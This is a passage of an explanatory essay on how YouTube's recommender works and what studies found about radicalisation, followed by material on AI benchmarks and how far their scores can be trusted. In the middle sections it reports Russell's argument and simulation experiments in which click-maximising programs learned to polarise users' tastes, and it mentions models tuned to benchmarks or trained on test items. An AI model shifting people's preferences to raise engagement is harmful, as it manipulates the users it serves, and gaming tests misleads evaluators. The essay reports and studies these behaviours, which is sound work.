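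The records that the system learns from are also biased. People can click only on what they see, and an earlier version of the recommender chose much of that, so a new version may learn to copy the old one's habits. Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google addressed this in another 2019 paper. They trained the recommender by reward and gave each recorded choice a weight:

weight = chance that the new version shows the video / chance that the old version showed it

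If the old version showed a video 1% of the time and the new one would show it 10% of the time, each recorded success counts ten times as much.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation from Chen's paper that shows what happens without the correction. The system chooses among ten items, worth 1 to 10 points. The old version shows the worst item most often, 10 times in 55, and the best item only once in 55. An uncorrected learner ends up choosing each item in proportion to its value times its past exposure. That product is 10 × 1 for the best item and 1 × 10 for the worst, so the learner shows them equally often and favours items of middling value. With the correction, the learner finds the best item.

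This correction suits a system that shows one item, but YouTube shows several, so Chen and colleagues added another correction for lists. In a second simulation, the two best items are worth 10 and 9 points and the rest are worth 1. The basic correction makes the system show the best item nearly every time, while the list correction gives the second-best item roughly 40% of showings. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this work by applying the same kind of weight to a series of choices within one visit.

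By 2024 YouTube had also replaced the hand-made formula that combined the predictions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe small neural networks, with roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, that learn to produce the final score:

score = click chance / (click chance + leaving chance) × lift

Lift is the extra long-term satisfaction that the networks predict if the user picks the video instead of leaving the page. Leaving has some value too, because the user may come back later through the home page or a search. Suppose people who see a video click on it 4% of the time and leave the page 1% of the time. The first part of its score is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. A video with 6% clicks and 6% departures gets only 0.5, so it ranks lower if the lift is the same. The system occasionally moves a random candidate to the top, which gives the engineers some evidence about videos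 it would not have put there.

### A language model that writes video codes

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a bigger change to the first stage. YouTube now gets some of its candidates from a version of Gemini, Google's family of large language models. This version writes out a video's code much as a chatbot writes a sentence.

The engineers first had to give every video a code that a language model could learn. A separate network compresses information about a video's content into a short series of code words that run from coarse to fine, like a library shelf mark. It also learns to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together. Next, the engineers trained the language model further on about 260 billion fragments of data. Half of the training examples were watch histories, and the other half matched codes with titles, captions and other text. Finally, they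 trained it to produce the code of the video a user clicked next, favouring clicks that scored well on a reward they had written by hand. In use, the model generates several likely codes, and YouTube's software looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5% of the codes don't correspond to a real video.

The engineers trained the model on seven days of YouTube data from July 2025, then had it predict what people watched on the eighth. In 28% of cases, the right video was among its ten suggestions, chosen from billions. Ten random picks from a billion videos would include the right one about once in 100 million tries. The model's result partly reflects YouTube's influence over its users. People often watch what the site has just suggested, so a model can score well partly by learning what the existing recommender tends to show.

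He and colleagues also tested how much of this skill came from Gemini's earlier training on ordinary text. All four models in the comparison had the final round of training, and the table gives the share of cases in which each had the right video among its ten suggestions:

| Starting point | Without the extra YouTube training | With the extra YouTube training |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 19% | 27% |
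| Pretrained Gemini model | 23% | 28% |

After the extra YouTube training, a model that started from Gemini did only one percentage point better than one that had never seen ordinary text outside YouTube's data. Most of the skill therefore seems to come from records of what people watch. This makes the recommender weaker evidence for general superiority than "YouTube runs on a language model" might suggest.

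Whether PLUM is better than the older system depends on the measure. People clicked on its suggestions of long videos 1.42 times as often, but watched 28% fewer minutes per view. They also watched a larger fraction of each video, so PLUM was probably suggesting shorter ones. In a live test, He and colleagues added PLUM's suggestions to the pool for some users, and the same number of extra suggestions from the older model for others. With PLUM, views rose by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, YouTube's short-form videos, while satisfaction rose by 0.06% and 0.39%. Other companies are also moving toward recommenders built on language models, and *GenRec* (2026) describes Netflix's ranker.

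### What engineers choose and what training finds

In all of these versions, training determines the numbers inside the networks. People decide what the system predicts, what information it gets and what counts as success, and these decisions make a large difference.

Covington and colleagues trained the network on watches instead of thumbs-up clicks because there were vastly more watches. They took the same number of training examples from each user so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate. They also had to withhold some information from the network. If someone has just searched for Taylor Swift, the video they are most likely to watch next is one from the results page, so a network given that search will fill the home page with the same results. Those predictions are accurate but useless as recommendations. The engineers solved the problem by discarding the order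 of people's searches, so that the network's input no longer showed which one came last.

People also decide which version goes live. They show the old version to one group of users and the new version to another, then compare what the groups do. Covington and colleagues based the final decision on these live tests because results on stored data did not always match the live results. Other people write the rules on what YouTube should remove or recommend less. Goodrow said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that reviewers first sort a sample of videos by hand, for instance as misinformation or acceptable, and a trained system then applies their judgements to the billions they could never watch.

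*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents, also built on Gemini, that have recently begun to do much of the engineers' tuning at YouTube. One agent proposes changes to the ranking model's code, trains the new versions and scores them on stored data. Another chooses the most promising versions and tests them on live users.

The agents can also rewrite the reward. In one case they added a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with the site, and the new reward beat the one people had designed. In another, they took two weeks to find values for four settings that improved results both on the target page and across YouTube, which people had tried and failed to do for several months. On average, the agents' changes did better on the YouTube-wide measure than 64% of the changes engineers had launched by hand in the previous six months.

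These results come from YouTube's own staff, who did not say what the measure was, and the largest gain on it was 0.08%. The agents also needed a good deal of guidance. Unless instructed to innovate, they tended to make tiny adjustments, such as changing a setting from 0.1 to 0.11. The agents rewrote the reward that the ranker learns from, but people supplied the initial research idea, set the safety limits, chose the business measures used to judge the new reward, and reviewed the results of the live tests.

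### Where it beats people, and where it can't compete

The recommender is better than its makers at predicting what a vast number of users will watch next. According to the Goodrow interview, people upload more than 500,000 hours of video to YouTube every day. Watching one day's uploads around the clock would take one person about 57 years. Prediction also requires knowledge of the users, so no team of engineers could do this job by hand.

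It is less clear how the recommender compares with a person choosing videos for just one user. None of the YouTube papers discussed here tests this. The recommender would almost certainly beat an engineer choosing for a stranger. A close friend might sometimes do better, because a friend knows things that a watch history doesn't show, such as that the user has an exam the next morning.

When the papers compare learned systems with formulas that people wrote, the learned systems lead by a small margin. When YouTube first replaced its hand-designed ranking formula with a learned one, Wu and colleagues measured a gain of 0.21% in long-term satisfaction, with a margin of error from 0.04% to 0.38%. A better model of how people click and leave then added 0.66%. The old formula was a strong baseline, since its inputs were learned predictions and an automatic search had tuned its weights. Even so,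 people came close where they could write a competing rule, and the recommender owes much of its superiority to its speed and the amount of data it uses.

The ranking network of 2016 can't be compared with its makers at other tasks, because it only takes information about a user and a video and returns a score. It can't answer a question, write code or explain its choice. It could rank a video highly without any grasp of what happens in it. At the time of the interview, Goodrow called YouTube's ability to analyse the content of videos "still somewhat crude". The software could tell that people were playing soccer, but probably not whether they were Manchester United or his daughter's team. PLUM's model can do more, since it can still write text after its training on YouTube data, but that ability comes from Gemini and isn't needed to pick videos.

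No version of the recommender can work out what would be good for a viewer beyond what YouTube measures. If a viewer would have been better off spending the evening with a book than watching two hours of videos, YouTube has no record of that unless it asks, and it surveys people about videos they watched. The engineers can add more signals, but they have to decide which ones matter.

### How well its makers understand it

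Some engineers who have built recommenders object when critics call these systems mysterious black boxes. They describe recommenders as ordinary engineering that takes constant manual work. They say the methods are mostly old and well understood, people choose the inputs carefully, and companies test every adjustment on huge numbers of users. A gain of half a percent on a secondary measure can be a major success.

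The YouTube papers largely support the objection. Covington and colleagues admitted that they still had to prepare inputs by hand despite using deep learning, and their ranking network used hundreds of inputs. The learned formula of 2024 is tiny compared with language models. The objection has weakened since then, because PLUM's main model has about 4.2 billion adjustable numbers and nobody can say what each of them does. But it is still right about how much the system depends on the people who run it.

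However, engineers can't predict how billions of people will respond to the system just by understanding its parts. They can calculate that a video earns 0.102 on the watch-time formula, but they can't use the formula to predict how video makers will change their work once they learn that minutes count. YouTube moved from clicks to minutes partly to discourage clickbait, but the ranking formula rewards very good videos with clickbait titles. The host of the Lex Fridman Podcast described how the creator of Veritasium, a popular science channel, had concluded that this combination works and had decided to keep making such videos.

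Live tests are also poorly suited to finding such effects. Wu and colleagues ran theirs for a matter of weeks, which is long enough to show which of two versions people watch more but too short to detect changes that take years. Live tests also compare two groups who use the same site at the same time, so any effect that reaches everybody, such as a change in the kind of videos people make, cancels out. Researchers have to study the users to find out whether the recommender changes what people believe, as some critics claim.

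## Recommenders as a warning example, and what studies of users found

People who warn about AI often point to YouTube's recommender, but they draw different lessons from it. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a science communicator at the Swiss university EPFL, thinks the problem has already arrived. In his conference talk *The fabulous endeavor*, Hoang (2020) counted the recommender among "today's most powerful AIs" and argued that making such systems reliably beneficial had become urgent. By power he means influence over what an enormous number of people see, so his argument doesn't depend on the recommender learning to do anything except pick videos.

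The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known accusation in The New York Times in March 2018. After she watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began to offer her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Outside politics, videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalising instruments of the 21st century" (quoted in Willison, 2018). A year later, in Scientific American's *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*, she argued that YouTube's software promotes whatever keeps people on the site because the company earns money by showing them advertisements, and that wild claims and outrage are good at keeping them there.

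Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, made a similar charge with data. He wrote a program that started from a search and then followed YouTube's suggestions. The Guardian examined the videos the program found most often before the 2016 American election, and reported in 2018 that about six in seven of those with a clear bias favoured Trump. The program had no watch history, so this was evidence of what YouTube suggested when it knew nothing about a viewer, not of what it suggested to actual viewers.

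Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system built to maximise clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable. He also argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and asks what a really intelligent system could do if such simple ones can do this.

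In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon treat recommenders as practice for aligning AGI, a term they leave undefined. They think researchers who learned to align recommenders, or make them serve what people value, would pick up methods that also work for AGI. They consider recommenders good practice because billions of people use them, so developers quickly learn whether an idea works, and because intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate them. Vendrov and Nixon guess that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of it for AGI, though Vendrov says he has very low confidence that their numbers mean anything. They also worry that well-aligned recommenders would lead people to trust more capable systems for which the same methods no longer worked. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders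 was quite weak.

These arguments need different evidence. Hoang's requires only that a recommender influence a great many people. Tufekci and Chaslot's claim is about what YouTube shows viewers, which outsiders can check by looking. Russell's is about what happens to people's tastes, which is much harder to check.

### Why a recommender might change its viewers

Russell's argument does not require the software to understand or intend anything. Suppose a viewer clicks on half of the ordinary videos that YouTube suggests but only 30% of the extreme ones. Suppose also that after five extreme suggestions the viewer's tastes shift, and from then on the viewer clicks on 80% of extreme videos. Over 20 suggestions, the two approaches earn:

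- ordinary videos throughout: 20 × 0.5 = 10 clicks
- extreme videos throughout: (5 × 0.3) + (15 × 0.8) = 13.5 clicks

If training rewards each suggestion only for its own click, the software will stick to ordinary videos, because an extreme one is less likely to be clicked. If training also rewards a suggestion for the viewer's later clicks, the software can learn to suggest extreme videos, provided they change viewers' tastes often enough to raise total clicks. When five extreme suggestions leave a viewer's tastes unchanged and the software goes back to ordinary videos, it gets 9 clicks instead of 10. With these numbers, the approach raises the average number of clicks only if it works on more than about 22% of viewers.

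The argument depends on three assumptions: training rewards the recommender for users' later behaviour, recommendations can change tastes, and the changed tastes bring more clicks. The first has been true of at least some versions of YouTube's recommender. The 2016 ranking network predicted how many minutes a user would watch from a single showing of a video, but the reward-trained system that Minmin Chen and colleagues described in 2019 also counted some of what people watched afterwards. That year, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Chen had told a conference the system could lead users toward a different state instead of recommending what they already knew.

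A "different state" may be harmless, and it may not involve a change of taste. Someone who has always liked pottery might discover a pottery channel and start watching it every night. The software can now predict their clicks more easily, but it has given them information without changing their preferences. Russell's argument requires a stronger change, in which people come to want things they would previously have turned down.

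Researchers have tested his reasoning on simulated users. In 2021 Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh built a simulated news service in which seeing partisan stories made users more likely to click on them later. They trained a program to maximise clicks over time, and it learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then show them stories that suited their polarised tastes.

In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues showed that developers might create this incentive by accident. They gave a program a repeated choice in which the move with the higher immediate reward lowered its reward in the next round. Training rewarded the program only for the current round, so it should have chosen that move every time. But when an outer procedure compared many copies of the program and replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, some programs learned to give up immediate reward for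 higher reward later. Companies do something similar when they test versions of a recommender against each other on live users for weeks and keep the best performer.

Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, tested a remedy in 2022. They trained a model to estimate how a given recommender would change people's preferences, and penalised recommenders that pushed those preferences too far from how they would otherwise have developed. With this penalty, the recommenders avoided manipulating the simulated users and still kept them engaged.

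All three experiments are evidence that training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists. Because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated environment responds, the results are not evidence that such a strategy exists on YouTube. Changing a real person's politics may be so slow and unreliable that a recommender always does better by showing people what they already like.

### Tracing paths to extreme videos

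Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for signs that real people had moved toward extreme videos. They counted Alt-right channels, which promote white supremacist ideas, as extreme. They compared these with two milder groups: the Alt-lite, which entertains such ideas but rejects the label, and the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects. They also included ordinary media channels for comparison, and in total collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments.

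About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had commented only on the two milder groups in an earlier year. People who had started by commenting only on the ordinary media channels never made up more than 6%. This is good evidence that many commenters moved from milder to more extreme channels, but it doesn't explain why. Someone who moved because a friend sent a link would have the same comment history as someone who followed YouTube's suggestions.

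Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than 2 million of YouTube's suggestions between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who followed them at random. YouTube then suggested channels as well as videos. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated user came across an Alt-right channel within five steps about 4% of the time by following suggested channels, and about 0.05% of the time by following suggested videos. These figures don't account for personalisation, which is most of what a recommender does.

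Muhammad Haroon and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, added the missing watch histories by creating 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers posing as viewers. Each puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 political videos from one part of the political spectrum, then accepted YouTube's next suggestion up to 20 times in a row. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left-wing) to +1 (very right-wing), based on the politicians and pundits followed by the Twitter users who shared it.

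Haroon and colleagues softened their conclusion about YouTube between the first draft and publication. The draft, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". Among right-wing videos shown to the right-wing sock puppets, the average score rose from 0.78 to 0.83 over the 20 steps. The published version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), put the rise at 0.77 to 0.79 and said such shifts were too small to be likely to matter for democracy.

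The published version still contains a reason for concern. The share of suggestions from channels on lists of conspiracy, extremist and otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets met at least one such suggestion. A low rate per suggestion and a high rate per viewer are compatible. If each of 20 suggestions has an independent 2% chance of coming from a listed channel, the chance of meeting at least one is

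1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

But the lists were broad, and included socialist and religious conservative channels alongside white nationalist ones.

The recommender also showed the puppets many videos that matched the politics of their training videos. For puppets trained on very right-wing videos, the first suggestion on the homepage was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for puppets trained on very left-wing videos was 58%. We would expect this from any recommender that gives people more of what they have watched. The puppets accepted every suggestion, so Haroon and colleagues measured what happens to a viewer who does the same.

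*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations, concludes that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". Experiments with puppet accounts and simulated clicks support the claim that this can happen, but researchers have to observe real viewers to learn how often people follow such pathways.

### What real viewers did

Some of the alarm about YouTube comes from the company's statement that recommendations account for 70% of watch time. That figure includes all viewing that began with a recommendation, which can be much more than the viewing that recommendations caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who is looking for winter gloves, notices a suggested hat and clicks on it. If the customer would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation saved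 them a search but did not cause the visit to the hat's page.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded what people watched and what YouTube suggested to them. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 American adults let a browser extension log their activity. Only 15% watched anything from an "alternative" channel, a category that includes Joe Rogan's podcast, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

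To count how often somebody fell down a "rabbit hole", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions in turn:

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
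| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Although one visit in 10,000 is very few, 3% of people can be a large number. YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, so if the sample was typical, 3% would be at least 7.5 million people in about five months. Most of them would have landed on an alternative channel, since only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist one. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

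People mostly reached these videos in other ways. About half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, such as through links on social media, and most views came from subscribers. People who had expressed hostile attitudes toward women in a 2018 survey watched far more of these videos in 2020 than others did, which suggests that the attitudes came before the viewing.

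However, the recommender had been running for years by 2018. In 2019 YouTube changed it to promote less of what the company calls borderline content, and it claims that the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations fell by 50%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most susceptible viewers may have become radical before the change. If so, a study of viewers in 2020 would find a small, committed audience that needed no further encouragement, as this one did.

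Browsing records also can't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to fill this gap. From a panel of 87,988 Americans they selected 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right news, who are rare. Four bots with YouTube accounts then watched the first 60 videos of a history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, taking the top suggestion beside the video, a random suggestion beside the video, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

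preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

On average, users chose more partisan videos than they would have seen by following YouTube's suggestions. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots watched videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, the suggestions beside the video no longer reflected the far-right history, though a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90.

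In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, Elizabeth Nolan Brown cites these results as further evidence that YouTube's algorithms aren't driving people to more extreme content. She is probably right about the average desktop user since 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to earlier versions of the recommender, that they had no data from phones, and that they compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

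Their experiment also can't settle Russell's claim, because a bot has no tastes to change. The researchers define a person's preference as the difference between that person's viewing and a bot's, but the person may have spent years clicking on YouTube's suggestions before the experiment began. If those suggestions had slowly given someone a taste for far-right videos, the formula would count that taste as the person's own.

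### Experiments on people

To detect changes of opinion, researchers have to randomly assign people to different recommendations and then ask their opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments of this kind with 8,883 participants. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In three of the experiments, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each following video from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or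 stayed about the same.

The one-sided suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The experiments could detect some effects, because the choice of the opening video did shift the attitudes of people with moderate views. The one-sided version was also more slanted than YouTube's current recommender, which partly answers the worry about earlier versions.

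But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. A shift too small to detect after one session could become large over several hundred or wear off by the next morning, and Liu and colleagues can't tell which would happen. They also say they can't rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable people. An average over thousands of participants could easily hide a large change in one person in a thousand.

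The evidence of influence is stronger on Twitter, now called X. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

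Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary. Tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the newest ones. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

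The participants did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked. When Milli and colleagues selected the tweets that people said they wanted to see, the selection contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more material that agreed with the reader's politics. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. People reported how they felt immediately after reading each tweet, so the study isn't evidence of a lasting change.

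Two later experiments on X ran for longer. In one, published in Science in late 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues followed 1,256 users during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts up or down in users' feeds if the posts expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. Seeing fewer of these posts made users feel about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in American public opinion. Because they altered the feeds themselves, they showed that ranking can change people's feelings, but not that X's own ranking had done so.

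In a 2023 experiment published in Nature in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 users to either X's own algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions in a conservative direction on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. It did not significantly change how people felt about the other party. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off.

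This difference helps explain earlier results. Brown's column cites experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, in which researchers replaced some people's algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no reduction in polarisation. If a feed has most of its effect early and that effect persists, an experiment that switches the feed off will not detect it. The same could be true of YouTube, where most adults in any study have already used the recommender for years.

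Of these studies, the one by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to supporting Russell, since a recommender changed what people thought and whom they chose to follow. But Russell also claims that the software gains by making people more predictable, and no experiment described here tested that. A company could test it by randomly assigning new users to a version trained only on immediate clicks or one trained on long-term engagement. It would then need to follow both groups for several years and regularly offer them the same neutral selection of videos, to see whether their tastes had diverged and whether the change had brought in more clicks. Outside researchers can't run this experiment because they don't control the training.

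### Whether the example is evidence for "soon"

Even if all the accusations were true, we would learn very little from the example about when AI systems will do nearly everything better than their creators. A superhuman recommender would be about as likely to exist if that were still far off.

A recommender that beats its engineers at predicting clicks would be almost as likely to exist if general superiority were far off. To build one, a company needs a huge stock of items, records of what many people clicked on, and a narrow question it can answer from those records. YouTube had all of these by 2016, and its recommender would still have beaten its engineers at predicting clicks if all other AI research had stopped that year. Someone might put the chance of such a recommender existing by now at 99% if general superiority is near and 97% if it is far off. The likelihood ratio would then be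 about 1.02, which would raise a 20% belief in the forecast to only 20.3%.

Even if Chen and colleagues had found rabbit holes everywhere, that would have shown only that YouTube's software has great influence and that people are easy to lead. Neither requires much intelligence in the software, just as a slot machine can keep people playing for hours without any intelligence. For the same reason, the weak evidence of radicalisation on YouTube isn't a reason to doubt the forecast.

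Recommenders have improved, and YouTube now gets some of its suggestions from a version of Gemini. But most of that model's skill at picking videos comes from YouTube's viewing records, so testing models like Gemini directly is a better way to measure how fast general ability is growing.

People who use the example can reply that they never meant it to predict a date. When Russell asks what a really intelligent system could do, he assumes greater intelligence and asks what would follow if the system's goals were as badly chosen as those of today's systems. Quanta Magazine used YouTube in this way in January 2020, presenting it as the most alarming case of an AI system whose goals don't match what people want. The AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the magazine that current methods put "a lot of burden on the designers" to foresee the consequences of the incentives they create, and that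 many engineers had made mistakes.

Russell's proposed solution, which follows from the same diagnosis, is to make machines uncertain about what people prefer, so that they have a reason to ask. Quanta Magazine describes a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet, when the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, Harriet will refuse whenever the value is negative, which is 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. A recommender that maximises watch time has no such reason to ask, because its goal includes no uncertainty about what viewers want.

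The defenders' reply is fair, but the claim about badly chosen goals can hold without mass radicalisation. The studies that matter most are therefore those that test whether a system did what its developers rewarded while users wanted something else. Milli and colleagues found this for political tweets. YouTube's move from clicks to minutes watched, and then to surveys, also suggests that its engineers found their earlier goals inadequate.

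The claim about stakes is harder to assess. YouTube changed its recommender after the criticism, which suggests that a company can correct this kind of mistake while it still controls the system. But billions of people had already used the earlier versions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that testing those versions now would require recreating YouTube as it was before 2019, which they believe is impossible.

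## Tests of AI models and the trends drawn from them

Researchers measure the general ability of AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To build one, they write the tasks, record the correct answers or write a program to check the model's answers, and set conditions such as how many attempts a model gets and whether it may search the web. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right.

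The choice of questions, and of the people a model is compared with, has a large effect on the result. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from more than 100 fields. The organisers tried each proposed question on the leading models of the time and dropped it if the models could answer it, so the first scores were bound to be low, whatever the models' general level. The exam is also very hard for any one person, since somebody who can translate an ancient inscription probably can't answer the questions on bird anatomy. A model that gets half the questions right almost certainly knows more of the answers than any single engineer who worked on it, but that compares only their breadth of knowledge.

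### How quickly hard benchmarks fell

Scores on hard benchmarks have often gone from almost nothing to nearly full marks within a year or two:

| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from over 100 fields | About 5% (January 2025) | About 25% (October 2025), 44% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one | Under 10% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) |
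| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn to play unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 63% (September 2026) |

The 2025 figures for Humanity's Last Exam come from Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They attribute the improvement largely to better training methods for reasoning rather than larger training runs. They also warn that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use. The 44% is Google's own figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools. With web search and the ability to run code, it scored 51%.

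A sudden jump in a score doesn't necessarily mean that progress has sped up. Suppose each new model quadruples the odds of solving a typical problem. If the first model has odds of 1 to 16, successive models score about 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. The steps in ability are equal, but the score rises fast in the middle and slowly at both ends.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 math problems, in July 2025. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning scores are too close to the top to show which model is better.

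The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank to 43 problems. These corrections can't explain most of the rise. Errors in the answer key can lower scores because correct answers are marked wrong, but even if half the original answers had been wrong, a model that could solve 98% of the problems would have scored far more than 5%.

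Exposure during training is harder to rule out. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch withheld some and OpenAI agreed not to train on the rest. The evidence of exposure is clearer for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real faults in public software. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit in which OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. The audit also found that, of 138 tasks that models often failed, at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score on such a benchmark can be too high or too low.

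François Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run his ARC-AGI puzzles. The foundation keeps the tasks that determine official scores private, which prevents models from memorising the answers. In February 2026 it verified a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. But a developer can generate any number of similar grid puzzles and train a model on them, which makes a high score weaker evidence of the quick learning that Chollet wanted to measure.

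### One model with two scores

The foundation made ARC-AGI-3 harder to practise for by replacing the puzzles with games. The system gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, see what they do and work out how to win. People can complete all of the games. Under the scoring rule at launch, a system also lost marks for being inefficient:

score on a level = (actions people needed / actions the system needed)²

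If people need 20 actions to finish a level and a model needs 40, the model scores (20/40)², or 25%. A model with a total of 0.5% could therefore have finished more than 0.5% of the levels but used far more actions than people need.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores that GPT-6 Astra got on the same day in September with different harnesses. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that shows it the task, carries out the actions it chooses, and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage what its model keeps in view.

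Changing the harness added 37 points, more than all the progress from March to July. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models. Anyone who compared Opus 5's 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% would mistake a difference in software for two months of progress. The 99.9% score is more relevant to whether anyone can now build a system that plays these games about as efficiently as people do. People can take notes during a long game, so it isn't obvious that a model should have to play without notes.

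The two scores are also relevant to the claim that AI systems learn their skills. The model kept well over half of its score without OpenAI's harness, so most of the skill probably came from training, and hand-written software supplied a good part of the rest. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

### METR's time horizon

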